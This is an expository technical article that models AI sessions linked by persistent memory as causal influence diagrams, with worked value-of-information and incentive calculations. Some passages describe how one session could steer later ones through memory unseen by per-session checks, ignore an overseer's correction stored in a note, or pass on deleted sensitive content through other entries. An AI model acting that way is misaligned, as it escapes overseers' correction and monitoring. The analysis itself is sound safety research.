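# Modeling AI sessions linked by persistent memory as causal influence diagrams with several decisions

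## Two sessions, a memory store and the diagram that connects them

An AI system has persistent memory when something it records in one conversation or task stays available to it in a later one. Language models, the systems behind chat and coding assistants, don't have this by themselves. A model answers from its trained weights and the text it is given, and it loses that text when the conversation ends. Developers therefore add memory by giving the system a place to keep notes and a way to read them back. The system then makes at least two choices each time it runs: what to answer and what to write down.

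Causal influence diagrams are graphs for analyzing choices of this kind. They show what each choice depends on, what it affects and which outcomes count as success. Sometimes the shape of the graph is enough to tell whether a system could gain by using a piece of information or by influencing part of its surroundings. Two questions about memory fit this form. One is whether a later run of the system uses the note an earlier run left, and the other is whether the earlier run writes the note for the sake of its effect on the later run. Developers usually want the later run to use the note. Writing the note for its effect can be just as harmless, since most memory features exist to help the next run, but it also means that one run has a reason to steer another through a channel that someone who checks each run separately might overlook.

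### Sessions and memory stores

A *session* is one run of the system, from its first input to its last output. Nothing carries over between sessions except through the *memory store*, a record that remains after a session ends and that later sessions read.

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, works roughly this way. *How Claude remembers your project*, published by Anthropic, explains that every session begins with a fresh context window, the stretch of text a model can consider at once. Two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions. The user writes instructions, and the model, Claude, writes notes on build commands, debugging insights and the user's code style preferences. Claude does not save notes every session. It decides what to save based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation. When the next session starts, Claude Code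 loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes.

Developers building their own products on Claude can get a similar effect with a separate tool. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude only requests file operations (view, create, edit, rename, delete), and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. Anthropic's interface adds an instruction telling Claude to check its memory directory before doing anything else, record progress as it works, and assume that its context might vanish at any moment. For software projects that span many sessions, Anthropic recommends updating a progress log at the end of each session so that the next one has an accurate starting point.

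The model's weights stay the same throughout. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), a taxonomy of agent memory systems, formally defines memory as acting on the output through retrieved text, without changing the weights. This simplifies the graph, which can show everything that passes between two sessions as a few arrows. A coding assistant also leaves behind changed program files that a later session can read. Under the definition above, those files belong to the store, whatever folder they are in.

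### Causal influence diagrams

Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to understand and predict the behavior of machine learning systems trained to optimize an objective. Every arrow in its diagrams stands for a causal relation, so changing a node from outside may change the nodes downstream of it but does not change those upstream.

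The diagram is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead in a circle. A *chance node* stands for an event or a fact about the world, a *decision node* for a choice the agent makes, and a *utility node* for a number the agent tries to make large. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. Physical activity is a chance node that affects both fitness and a second chance node, the step count on a fitness tracker. The system has the step count but cannot measure activity directly, so the recommendation has an arrow from the step count and none from activity. An arrow into a decision is an *information link*, which shows what the agent knows when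 it chooses.

The graph contains no numbers. A model adds them by giving every node a finite set of possible values and every node except the decisions a probability distribution that depends on its parents. Decisions have no distribution in the model because the agent chooses how to make them. A *decision rule* maps the information available at one decision to a choice, possibly with some randomness, and a *policy* is a set of rules, one for each decision in the graph. A policy determines the expected sum of the utility nodes, and an *optimal policy* maximizes it.

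The 2021 paper defines a stricter version of the same idea, called a structural causal influence model. Each chance or utility node is a deterministic function of its parents and a private noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Because all the randomness comes from the noise terms, we can hold them fixed and ask counterfactual questions about a single case, such as what a session would have answered if the note had been different.

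Everitt and colleagues also distinguish between a graph that *admits* an incentive and a particular model that *has* it. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. If a graph does not admit an incentive, no choice of numbers can produce one. If it does, the numbers are needed to determine whether a particular model has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that results read off a graph hold even where nobody knows the quantities involved, but therefore do not show how strong an incentive is.

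### The running example

No published work appears to draw a memory write as a decision node in a causal influence diagram. *Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It models reading and writing as separate decisions in a sequential decision problem but uses no diagram. The two-session diagram here therefore applies published definitions to a new case, and its values come from direct calculation.

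Suppose a user prefers either brief answers (S = 0) or detailed ones (S = 1), and the two are equally likely. In session 1 the system observes S, for instance because the user mentions it. It then gives a reply, A1, and writes a note, W1. The memory store, M1, holds a copy of the note. In session 2 the user returns but doesn't mention the preference, so the system sees only M1 before giving its reply, A2. Each reply that matches S scores one point.

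| Node | Type | Arrows in from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | chance | none | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 |
| A1 | decision | S | 0 or 1 |
| W1 | decision | S | 0 or 1 |
| M1 | chance | W1 | same as W1 |
| A2 | decision | M1 | 0 or 1 |
| R1 | utility | S, A1 | 1 if A1 = S, otherwise 0 |
| R2 | utility | S, A2 | 1 if A2 = S, otherwise 0 |

The arrows from S to R1 and from S to R2 mean that the user's preference persists. Without the arrow to R2, a record of S would be useless in session 2. A link from A1 to W1 would let the write also depend on the reply, but it could not raise the total because the write can already depend on S.

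With the store in place, the best total score is 2. Session 1 replies A1 = S, which earns R1 = 1, and writes W1 = S. The store then holds S, and session 2 replies A2 = M1, which earns R2 = 1. No policy can do better, since neither score can exceed 1.

Without the store, session 2 observes nothing, so whatever rule it follows, it replies 1 with some probability q that does not depend on S. The reply is right with probability q when S is 1 and 1 − q when S is 0, which averages to q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. Session 1 still earns its point, so the best total is 1.5, half a point less than with the store.

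That figure assumes that writer and reader fit together. Leaving randomness aside, session 1 has four possible rules for the note and session 2 has four possible rules for the reply. The expected value of R2 for each pair is:

| | A2 = M1 | A2 = 1 − M1 | A2 = 0 always | A2 = 1 always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 = S | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| W1 = 1 − S | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| W1 = 0 always | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
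| W1 = 1 always | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two pairs of writing and reading rules reach 1. In the first, session 1 writes down the preference and session 2 reads the note literally. In the second, session 1 writes the opposite of the preference and session 2 reads the note as meaning its opposite. A perfectly informative note read the wrong way gives 0, which is worse than having no note. So whether a way of writing is good depends on how session 2 reads the note, and vice versa.

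Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, measure memory in the same units. They define the value of a stored state as the lowest expected loss attainable with an empty memory minus the lowest expected loss attainable with that state. If a wrong reply in session 2 has a loss of 1, the store in the example has a value of 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. In almost the same case, with a fair bit and a memory that holds it, they consider a reader that always answers 0. This reader errs half the time whether the memory holds the bit or nothing, although a better reader would gain 1/2 from the same store. An experimenter who empties the store and sees no change in the success rate has therefore learned that this reader doesn't benefit from the note, but cannot yet conclude that the note was worthless.

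The reverse mistake is to infer that a session used a note because the note is relevant to the question. *Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems* (2026) distinguishes a memory's relevance from its influence and proposes treating each recall as an intervention that an operator can observe and reverse. In the two-session diagram, this means changing M1 by hand, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether A2 changes.

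The example also shows that a graph can admit a useful note even when a particular model with that graph has none. If the graph stays the same but S is 1 with probability p, the best total with the store is still 2. Without the store, session 2 guesses the more likely preference and is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The store therefore adds the smaller of the two: 1/2 when p is 1/2, 0.1 when p is 0.9, and nothing when p is 1, because everyone then knows the preference in advance.

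### Why the write is separate from the reply

One could draw session 1 with a single decision that covers both the reply and the note and has four possible values and arrows to R1 and M1. Any finding about what session 1 has reason to do would then apply to the reply and the note together. An analyst might establish that the combined decision affects R2 through the store without knowing whether that finding concerns the reply, which the user reads, or the note, which the user may never open. In an overview of incentive analysis on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same drawback in the more drastic step of treating a whole policy as one decision, which makes it impossible to say which decision an incentive belongs to.

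The separation also matches how the software works. In the memory tool, each write is a separate request with its own command. Sun and colleagues further split writes into additions and deletions, treating an update as a deletion followed by an addition. They take special care with deletion because it may be irreversible. They attach estimates of long-term value and uncertainty to every proposed change to the store, but they choose what to read by its immediate relevance, because retrieval leaves the store unchanged.

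Their framework's objective sums contributions over all present and future steps, so it scores every write by its later effects from the outset. That is a reasonable way to design a memory manager, and it settles the second of the two opening questions by assumption. The two-session diagram deliberately leaves that question open by making R1 and R2 separate nodes. Session 1 may be scored on R1 alone or on R1 + R2, and the graph can represent either.

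### Why the store is a chance node

The memory store is a chance node even if it copies its parent exactly. A chance node is any node whose behavior the model fixes in advance, random or not, and no session chooses how the store behaves. Session 1 chooses what to submit (W1), but the software determines what the store then holds (M1), and the two can differ. Anthropic advises developers to strip sensitive data before saving a file, to cap file sizes, and to delete files that nobody has opened for a long time. Each of these practices changes the distribution of M1 given W1 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

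Suppose the store is unreliable and flips the bit with probability e, where e is at most 1/2. Session 2 does best by trusting the note. It is then right with probability 1 − e, so the best total falls from 2 to 2 − e. At e = 1/2 the note carries no information about the bit, and the best total is 1.5, the same as with no store.

Using separate nodes for the write and the store also lets the diagram represent tampering and correction. A user who edits the memory file intervenes on M1. That can change A2 and R2, but nothing upstream, such as session 1's reply or its original note. If another trained model managed the store and chose what to keep, its choices would also be decisions and would need a decision node between W1 and M1.

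### Retrieval

In the basic diagram, session 2 observes the store itself, but in real systems it sees only what has been loaded from the store. Claude Code, for example, loads only the first part of its notes at startup, so a session can start without seeing a line further down the file. To represent this, one adds a chance node L2 for the text that session 2 has loaded, draws an arrow from M1 to L2, and moves the information link so that it runs from L2 to A2. Suppose the note loads with probability r and session 2 otherwise sees a blank. Session 2 is then right with probability r + (1 − r)/2, and the best total is 1.5 + r/2, so even a store with perfect contents adds little when r is small.

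With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude must issue a command to view a file, so reading is a choice. Session 2 then has two decisions, whether to open the note and what to reply, and L2 depends on both the store and the decision to open the note. The extra decision matters when reading takes time or money. Lin and colleagues show that an optimal reader obtains a piece of evidence when the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for obtaining it. In the running example the improvement is 1/2, so session 2 should open the note if the penalty is below half a point. The improvement can also vary with what the reader already knows. In Lin and colleagues' example of three linked projects, an archived receipt is worth 1/8 if the first project is unfinished and 3/8 if it is complete. With a penalty of 1/4, the best reader opens the archive only if the first project is complete.

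### Summaries and transcripts

Some systems save a short summary that the model writes, and others save the whole exchange. In the diagram, a summary gives the store a single incoming arrow, from W1, so session 2 learns about session 1 only through what session 1 chose to write. A full transcript adds arrows from S and A1, because the store also records what the user said and what the system replied. In the example, session 2 can then read the preference directly and score its point whatever session 1 wrote.

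Under two conditions, Lin and colleagues prove that a reader's lowest attainable loss with the full transcript is no higher than with a summary, which in turn is no higher than with neither. A reader of the transcript must be able to produce the summary itself within its own compute limits, and a reader of the summary must be free to ignore it. The first condition is more likely to fail, because a reader that loses track of a very long transcript cannot in practice recreate a good summary of it.

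In the running example, a one-bit note is large enough because the user's preference is a single bit. Suppose instead that the user has two independent preferences, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that session 2 faces a question about one of them, each equally likely to come up. Session 1 has to choose what to record before it knows which question that will be. If its one-bit note records the first preference, session 2 is always right about that preference and right half the time about the other, or 3/4 of the time overall. By a result of Lin and colleagues, avoiding such errors generally requires one memory state for every distinct pattern of correct answers across the possible histories. If the history consists of n bits and session 2 may be asked about any one of them, the store needs 2 to the power n states, so it must keep the entire history.

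Which form works better with real models depends partly on the model that reads it. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through a task and let a successor take over, either from the program files alone or with material from its predecessor. When both agents were Qwen models, written summaries raised the share of solved tasks from 46.4 to 51.4 percent over 181 runs and cut the number of agent events by 46 percent. Summaries did slightly better than structured notes with two of the three successor models and slightly worse with the third. These differences of about one percentage point or less are too small to rank the formats, but they are consistent with the table of rule pairs above, where the same note can be more useful to one reader than to another.

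### From two sessions to n

The diagram repeats the same nodes for each session. Session t has an input, the portion of the store it has loaded, a reply At, a write Wt and a score Rt. Arrows from Wt and the previous store lead to the updated store, Mt. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same loop with two functions. One reads from memory given the current input, so what a session retrieves depends on what the user has just asked. The other produces the next state of the memory from the current state, the input, the action and the feedback. In a well-designed system, this second function appends new entries, summarizes, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. The arrow from the old store to the new one represents all of these operations. It also creates a directed path from the first write to every later session, which is why a single bad write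 can do damage for many steps.

The running example extends to n sessions if only the first observes S and each later session copies the note forward. With the store, the best total is n. Without it, the best total is 1 + (n − 1)/2, because every session after the first must guess. For n = 2, these totals are 2 and 1.5, as before.

When each session copies the note forward, errors can accumulate in a way that two sessions cannot show. Suppose the store flips the bit with probability e each time a session rewrites the note. By session t the note has gone through t − 1 rewrites, and it is still right with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2e)^(t − 1)/2. With e = 0.1, this probability is 0.9 for session 2, about 0.70 for session 5 and about 0.58 for session 9. If every session instead read the note as stored after session 1, it would stay at 0.9.

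Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured a similar loss in language models. In 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules, a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history, while a chain of eight agents played once each and passed on notes of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, which after eight generations had learned as much as the single agent had after about four plays. The gap disappeared when each new agent received the complete record of earlier plays, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. When agents could consult the complete record to write their notes, but their successors still received only 300 characters, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss on the worlds where it was largest, so most of the loss there came from writing summaries of summaries.

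In terms of the diagram, Liu changed only the information links into the write. In the ordinary chain, these links come from the last note and the current session. In the improved chain, they also come from the records of all earlier sessions. The writers in the experiment mostly failed because they had not yet worked out the rule. Session 1 in the running example sees S directly, so the comparison with the flipped bit is loose in this respect.

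### What the arrow from the write does and does not establish

Every version of the diagram has a directed path from W1 through the store to what session 2 observes. The path represents the causal fact that if session 1 had written something else, session 2 would have had something else to read. This is true of any system with a memory file, even one whose notes come from a fixed script that saves the last ten lines of every conversation.

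A note can have that effect even if the system did not choose it *for* that effect. Suppose R1 is the only score that shapes session 1's behavior. R1 depends on the reply and on S but not on the note, so session 1 gets the same score under all four ways of writing the note. It may still write W1 = S, and session 2 may still benefit, but the benefit is then a by-product. Everitt and colleagues exclude such by-products from their definition of a control incentive, the formal version of having a reason to influence something. Even if every optimal policy affects a variable in the same way, no such incentive exists unless the agent's own utility depends on that variable. They proved their results for diagrams with a single decision. The two-session diagram has three, so applying those results to it requires assumptions about the other two.

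The note itself also doesn't show why the model wrote it. A line in a memory file saying that the user prefers brief answers could be there because the prompt told the model to keep notes, because training made note-taking a habit, or because the model chose that line for its effect on the next session. The file is the same in all three cases, and session 2 receives the same bit. Telling the cases apart requires knowing which score shaped the write, and the path from W1 to A2 does not show that.

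## When a later session has reason to use what it reads

Session 2's use of the note is easier to analyze than session 1's reasons for writing it, because the reply A2 affects only one score. Session 2 has reason to use the note if doing so raises the expected value of R2, which requires the note to help it choose a higher-scoring reply. The graph shows whether a note can help in this way, but how much it helps depends on the model's probabilities and scores.

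### Paths that carry information

The test is *d-separation*, a rule for reading independence off a graph. Two nodes are d-separated by a set of known nodes if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. In a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y), knowing W blocks the path. Where two arrows meet (X → W ← Y), W is a *collider*, and it blocks the path unless W or something downstream of it is known. If two nodes are d-separated, learning the value of one gives no further information about the other in any model with that graph.

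Colliders are less intuitive. In the two-session diagram, the score R2 is a collider because the preference S and the reply A2 both have arrows into it. Knowing R2 connects these two causes. For example, someone who knows that session 2 replied briefly, and then learns that the reply scored a point, can infer that the user prefers brief answers.

### Material observations and requisite links

Everitt and colleagues call an observation *material* if removing its information link lowers the best attainable expected utility. The note in the running example is material because the best total falls from 2 to 1.5 without it. This drop of half a point is the note's *value of information*. For something that a decision does not yet observe, the value of information is how much adding the link would raise the best attainable expected utility. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) describes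 this as solving the decision problem many times while varying the informational assumptions for one variable at a time. Each solution gives the best result that any policy could achieve with those links, and the best policy may change when a link is removed.

A link from X to a decision D is *nonrequisite* if D and its other observations d-separate X from every utility node downstream of D. Otherwise it is *requisite*. For diagrams with a single decision D, and X not downstream of D, Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits positive value of information for X exactly when the link from X to D is requisite. If X were downstream of D, the link would create a cycle.

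One half of this is straightforward, because an observation that carries no information about the score cannot improve it. The other half is harder, because an informative observation does not always change the best decision. Suppose S is 1 with probability 0.9 and the store flips the bit with probability 0.2. The probability that S is 1 is then about 0.97 if the note is 1, and still about 0.69 if the note is 0. Session 2 should reply 1 either way, so the note does not improve its expected score, even though it is informative. Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct, for every graph with a requisite link, a model in which the observation is material. In the simplest version, a random bit affects both the observation and the utility, and the decision scores 1 if it matches the bit.

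Materiality applies to what a decision observes, while a *response incentive* can apply to anything upstream of the decision. A policy responds to X if changing X from outside would change the decision in at least one case, and a model has a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. For a single decision, the graph admits a response incentive on X exactly when a directed path from X to the decision remains after all nonrequisite links are deleted. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and their gender. Gender has no bearing on grades, so the link from gender to the prediction is nonrequisite. Race affects which high school a student attends, so the graph admits a response incentive on race even though the predictor never observes it.

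### The note in session 2

To apply these results to A2, we take session 1's rules as given for the moment, with W1 = S, so that A2 is the only decision left. The only utility node downstream of A2 is R2. The path M1 ← W1 ← S → R2 is open because it consists of a chain and a fork, and session 2 knows neither W1 nor S. The link from M1 is therefore requisite, since the note carries information about S, which affects R2.

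A directed path S → W1 → M1 → A2 also remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on the preference. This model has one because its only optimal rule is A2 = M1, under which the reply would have been different if the user had preferred the other kind of answer.

This argument doesn't depend on R1, so a session can have a response incentive on a note even if its decisions are optimized only for its own score. A developer can't tell from a system's heavy reliance on its memory whether training rewarded the system across sessions.

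Whether session 2 has reason to use the note also depends on what else it observes. If it also saw S, the note's link would become nonrequisite, because S would block the only path. But an extra observation can also make a note informative. Suppose the user's account has a default setting K, equally likely to be 0 or 1 and unrelated to S, and session 1 records only whether the user wants to depart from it, so W1 is 0 if S = K and 1 otherwise. Session 2 sees the note and the default. It can work out S from the two together, but either one alone leaves it guessing, with an expected score of 1/2. In the graph, W1 is a collider on the path K → W1 ← S → R2, and observing the note, which is downstream of W1, opens that path. Someone who tested whether the default predicts the preference would find no relation and might wrongly conclude that session 2 doesn't need the default.

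### A fresh task

If session 2 instead has an unrelated task, such as a sum whose answer is right or wrong regardless of the explanation's length, an arrow from a new node T, the sum, replaces the arrow from S to R2, and session 2 observes T. Every path from M1 to R2 now goes through A2. The direct path, M1 → A2 → R2, is closed because A2 is known. The other path, M1 → A2 ← T → R2, is open at the collider A2 but closed at T, which session 2 also knows. The link from the note is therefore nonrequisite and has zero value in every model with this graph, and there can be no response incentive on the note or on S.

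The result is only that some optimal policy ignores the note, so session 2 may still use it. If two replies would score equally well, an optimal policy may choose between them based on an old note. A trained model also need not be optimal.

The same result is more worrying when the note contains an instruction. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, point out that if a human overseer's correction can reach a decision only through immaterial observations, some optimal policies ignore the correction. Suppose a user tells session 1 never to delete files without asking, and session 1 writes this down. If session 2's score does not depend on whether it asks, the score gives it no reason to obey the note.

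### When the writer is also choosing

W1 and A1 are both decisions, so session 1's rules are not fixed. When there are several decisions, one can sometimes compensate for a link lost at another, so the single-decision criterion no longer settles the question.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend it to some diagrams of this kind. Much earlier work assumed that a decision maker remembers all its previous observations and choices. Van Merwijk and colleagues instead let each arrow show whether a later decision can see an earlier variable, which suits sessions that forget everything outside the store. They do need a weaker condition, *solubility*: it must be possible to put the decisions in an order such that each one can be made optimally without knowing which rules the earlier ones followed.

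The formal test adds to each decision a parent node that stands for its decision rule. A graph is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, for each one, its observations and its own choice d-separate the rules of all earlier decisions from the utilities it can affect. The running example fails this test whichever way one orders the write and the second reply:

| Order | Decision tested | Known nodes | Path left open |
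|---|---|---|---|
| W1 before A2 | A2 | M1, A2 | rule for W1 → W1 ← S → R2 |
| A2 before W1 | W1 | S, W1 | rule for A2 → A2 → R2 |

In the first row, W1 is a collider and M1 lies downstream of it, so knowing M1 opens the path. Seeing S would close it again, but session 2 cannot see S. This means session 2 has to know how session 1 writes notes before it can interpret one, and session 1 has to know how session 2 will interpret a note before it can write one. Because of this mutual dependence, the example had two equally good pairs of writing and reading rules. The first reply, A1, can go anywhere in the order.

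The path opens even when the diagram includes the store as a chance node between W1 and A2. Session 2 would know the collider, W1, if W1 pointed straight at A2. With the store in between, it knows a descendant of W1 instead, and conditioning on a descendant of a collider also opens the path.

Van Merwijk and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a human suggests an action at each step and an AI system sees only the suggestion. The suggestion can have positive value, which they take as a formal version of the claim that the system can learn about its reward from human orders. Like a later session reading a note from session 1, the system reads a message from someone who knows more. But they assume that the human's policy has already been selected, so the suggestion is a chance node and the graph is soluble, whereas session 1's rule for writing the note has not yet been selected.

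### The complete criterion for soluble diagrams

In a soluble diagram, the criterion is applied by deleting nonrequisite information links one at a time. Each deletion may make another link nonrequisite, so the remaining links are rechecked after each one until no nonrequisite links are left. The order of deletion does not affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that a link deleted in this way has no value in any model. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that if a link from a chance node survives, observing that node has strictly positive value in some model with that graph.

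The proof is difficult because a later decision can make an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose D comes first and D′ second, and both can observe a random bit X. If the only reward is a point for reporting X, D has no need to observe X, because D′ can report it alone. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore give D′ a task that depends on D. Two more random bits are hidden at positions 0 and 1. D picks a position, and D′ observes that position and its bit. D′ then reports a position and a bit, earning one point if the bit is correct for that position and another if the position equals X. D′ can be certain of the bit only at the position D picked, so earning both points every time requires D to observe X and pick position X.

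With the link from X to D, the best expected total is 2. Without it, D can do no better than always picking the same position. D′ can still report position X, but half the time it has to guess the bit there, so the expected total falls by a quarter of a point to 1.75.

For longer chains, the proof repeats this step for every decision that has to pass information on, and the resulting tasks form a tree. To keep the tasks from interfering with one another, Van Merwijk and colleagues use transformations that copy nodes while preserving the information available at each decision. They then solve the model backwards from the last decision, which is possible because the model is soluble.

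### What a full transcript changes

If session 2 can read the whole of session 1, it can see what the user said, and the diagram should become soluble, provided one draws the contents of the transcript as separate information links. If one draws the transcript as a single store node with arrows from S, A1 and W1, the graph shows that the file depends on S but not that it contains S word for word, so d-separation still treats S as unknown.

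For the running example, the link that matters is S → A2. With it, session 2 knows S, the open path in the first row of the table closes, and the graph passes the test with the decisions in the order A1, W1, A2. (If the transcript also shows session 1's reply, so that A1 has a link to A2, the write must observe that reply too for the graph to pass.)

The deletion procedure then removes the link from M1 to A2, which is nonrequisite because S blocks the path M1 ← W1 ← S → R2. Without that link, the write no longer affects any utility, so the procedure also removes the link from S to W1. Only the links from S to the two replies remain. The separate note is therefore immaterial in every model with this graph. This assumes that session 2 can find the relevant line in the transcript, a condition Lin and colleagues also had to impose on readers.

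### Two replies that must match

The 2022 theorem excludes records of earlier decisions, a kind of observation that memory systems often contain. Van Merwijk and colleagues explain why using the graph D → D′ → U, with another arrow from D to U. Suppose session 1 has to choose a name for a variable in a program, session 2 has to use a name for the same variable, and the program works only if the two names match. A record of session 1's choice has zero value, because a policy can fix both choices in advance. If both sessions always use the name "count", for example, they match without a record. The record still passes the graphical test, because the first choice directly affects the score.

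Carey and colleagues give a more general account. Under a deterministic policy, a decision is known if all its observations are known, because anyone who knows the policy can work it out. A decision that observes nothing is therefore always known. Randomized policies never beat the best deterministic one, so the analysis can ignore them.

The argument assumes that the best policy can set both replies. If session 1 instead had to pick its name by coin toss, session 2 would match it only half the time without a record, so the record would be worth half a point.

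### A write that passes on something random

A memory write differs from these matching replies because the writer has usually seen something that the reader hasn't. Carey and colleagues single out the smallest graph with this feature. In it, a random bit and the second of two decisions both affect the outcome. The first decision observes the bit, and the second observes only the first decision. If we label the bit S, the first decision W1, the second A2 and the outcome R2, this graph is the running example's memory write without a separate node for the store.

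Earlier criteria could not say whether the second decision might need to observe the first. The 2022 theorem does not apply, both because the observation is a decision and because the graph is insoluble. Lee and Bareinboim had published a more powerful test in 2020 that doesn't require solubility. As Carey and colleagues set it out, the test tries to show that certain decisions can do without certain observations. It counts as known every decision whose own observations are known, and it looks for an order of the variables that meets three requirements:

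- The decisions in question and the observations they keep separate the outcome from the rules of those decisions.
- Each observation they keep is likewise independent of earlier rules and of the observations they drop, given what comes before it.
- Every decision comes after its causes and before its effects.

A further condition is, roughly, that the decisions can work out the dropped observations from the ones they keep. The record of a matching reply meets all of these conditions, so the test correctly finds it immaterial. The write graph fails the first requirement, but this is inconclusive because failing the test doesn't prove that an observation is material.

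Carey and colleagues settled the case by constructing an example. The bit is a fair coin toss, and the outcome is 1 if the second decision equals the bit and 0 otherwise. When the second decision sees the first, the first can copy the bit and the second can copy the first, so the expected outcome is 1. When it doesn't, the highest expected outcome is 0.5. The observation is therefore material, and it raises the expected outcome by 0.5, as the note does in the running example.

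They then generalized the result to a class of graphs that includes insoluble ones. Every decision must be able to affect the outcome, and every observation must carry some information about the outcome beyond what the decision's other observations provide. The third condition is stricter and requires each observation to stay connected to the outcome even given all the other decisions, what those decisions observed, and everything that follows deterministically from these. If the whole graph meets these conditions, then for every observation in it there is a model in which that observation is material. So the first of Lee and Bareinboim's requirements is not an artifact of their proof. If no observation in a graph can meet it, no other argument from the graph alone could show that any of the observations is useless.

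The theorem does not cover the two-session diagram as drawn. When the remembered item is itself a decision, the third condition leaves out what that decision observed, so S remains unknown and connects the note to the outcome. Adding a chance node for the store between the write and the reply means the remembered item is no longer a decision. What the write observed, including S, then counts as known, which blocks the connection. The first reply would cause the same problem even without the store, because it also observes S, but it has no effect on R2, and one can leave it out when analyzing that score.

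Direct calculation avoids this problem. If a remembered decision is material in some model, we can insert a store that copies the decision exactly and let the later decision observe the store. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, with or without the link, so the store is material by the same amount. The published result about remembered decisions therefore carries over to memory stores, even though its graphical conditions do not.

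### What remains open

Carey and colleagues leave open whether Lee and Bareinboim's test catches every observation that the graph alone can prove immaterial. They dealt with the first requirement and tried to extend the proof to the other two, but found that information can reach a decision by routes they did not intend in the constructed model. In one of their graphs, the final decision can recover a value from its other observations. Hiding the value at one of these and adding noise at another makes the direct observation material again, with a best expected total of 10.99 with it and 10.95 without. But two extra decisions can encode the value in the difference between their choices. The final decision can then recover the value by comparing them, so the best expected total, now 11, no longer requires the direct observation.

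A system that writes several notes has many such routes. Removing a sensitive entry from memory may not keep its content from later sessions if the sessions in between had a reason to pass it on in other entries.

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), includes this work and also presents it as a step toward a complete criterion. The extension of response incentives to several decisions is unfinished too. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) outlines how it might work, and van Merwijk and colleagues list it as future work. In the running example, we can check directly that both optimal pairs of rules make A2 depend on M1, so a response incentive exists when all three decisions are open. Its direction is not determined, because a user who edits the note from 0 to 1 changes the reply to 1 under one pair and to 0 under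 the other.

Researchers have made faster progress on a related problem. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study decision trees in which the decision maker forgets things it once knew. They define the *value of recall* as the best attainable payoff with perfect memory divided by the best attainable without it, and take the largest such ratio over all nonnegative payoffs. With the payoffs in the running example, the ratio for session 2's score is 1 divided by 1/2, or 2.

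Berker and colleagues calculate the value of recall in general using conflict graphs, which join two outcomes if reaching them requires different actions in situations the decision maker cannot tell apart. The value of recall is the largest fractional chromatic number among these graphs. This number is a version of the chromatic number, which is the fewest colors needed so that no two joined outcomes share a color. In the example, the two successes are a brief reply to a user who wants brevity and a detailed reply to a user who wants detail. These outcomes conflict, so they need two colors.

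The result assumes that the decision maker never passes through the same decision point twice without noticing. It also requires a fully drawn tree, so it does not provide a criterion for influence diagrams. Deciding whether the value of recall reaches a given threshold is complete for a complexity class above NP, so the usual solvers for hard logical problems are not enough unless the hierarchy of complexity classes collapses.

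### Removing a memory from a system that stays the same

Value of information compares the best policy with a link to the best policy without it. An experimenter who deletes a note from a deployed system measures something else, because the model that reads the store does not change. The two quantities can differ in size and even in sign. Take four versions of session 2, all facing the accurate note W1 = S:

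| How session 2 behaves | Expected R2 with the note | Expected R2 with an empty store | Measured effect of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the note, guesses if there is none | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always replies 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reverses the note, guesses if there is none | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Follows the note, gives no usable reply if there is none | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value of information is 1/2 in every row because it does not depend on how this session behaves. It can never be negative, because a decision maker who is free to re-optimize can always ignore an observation. The last row is the easiest to misread. Deleting the note loses a full point there, but half of that loss occurs only because the reader never learned to manage without notes. A better reader would lose only half a point.

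Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, define the utility of a memory by an experiment of this sort, as the expected task outcome with the memory in the store minus the expected outcome without it, with the language model frozen. They show that this effect equals the probability that the system retrieves the memory for a given question multiplied by the difference the memory makes once retrieved. To measure that difference, they swap the memory for another one so that the amount of retrieved text stays the same. In the running example with a reader that follows the note, the product is r × 1/2, where r is the probability that the note loads.

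If r is 0, the measured effect is 0 whatever the note contains. An estimate near zero can therefore mean that the memory is useless or that the system never retrieved it, and deleting it is safe only in the first case. This problem was common in tests. The effect could not be estimated for 54 percent of the memories needed to answer the questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark with histories of about 490 turns, and for 67 percent in LoCoMo, which consists of conversations over several sessions. The needed memories that Mem0, a deployed memory system, failed to retrieve had a median rank of 139 among 291 stored memories. Randomly adding and removing memories in the store did not solve the problem, because 52.2 percent of those changes left the retrieved text unchanged.

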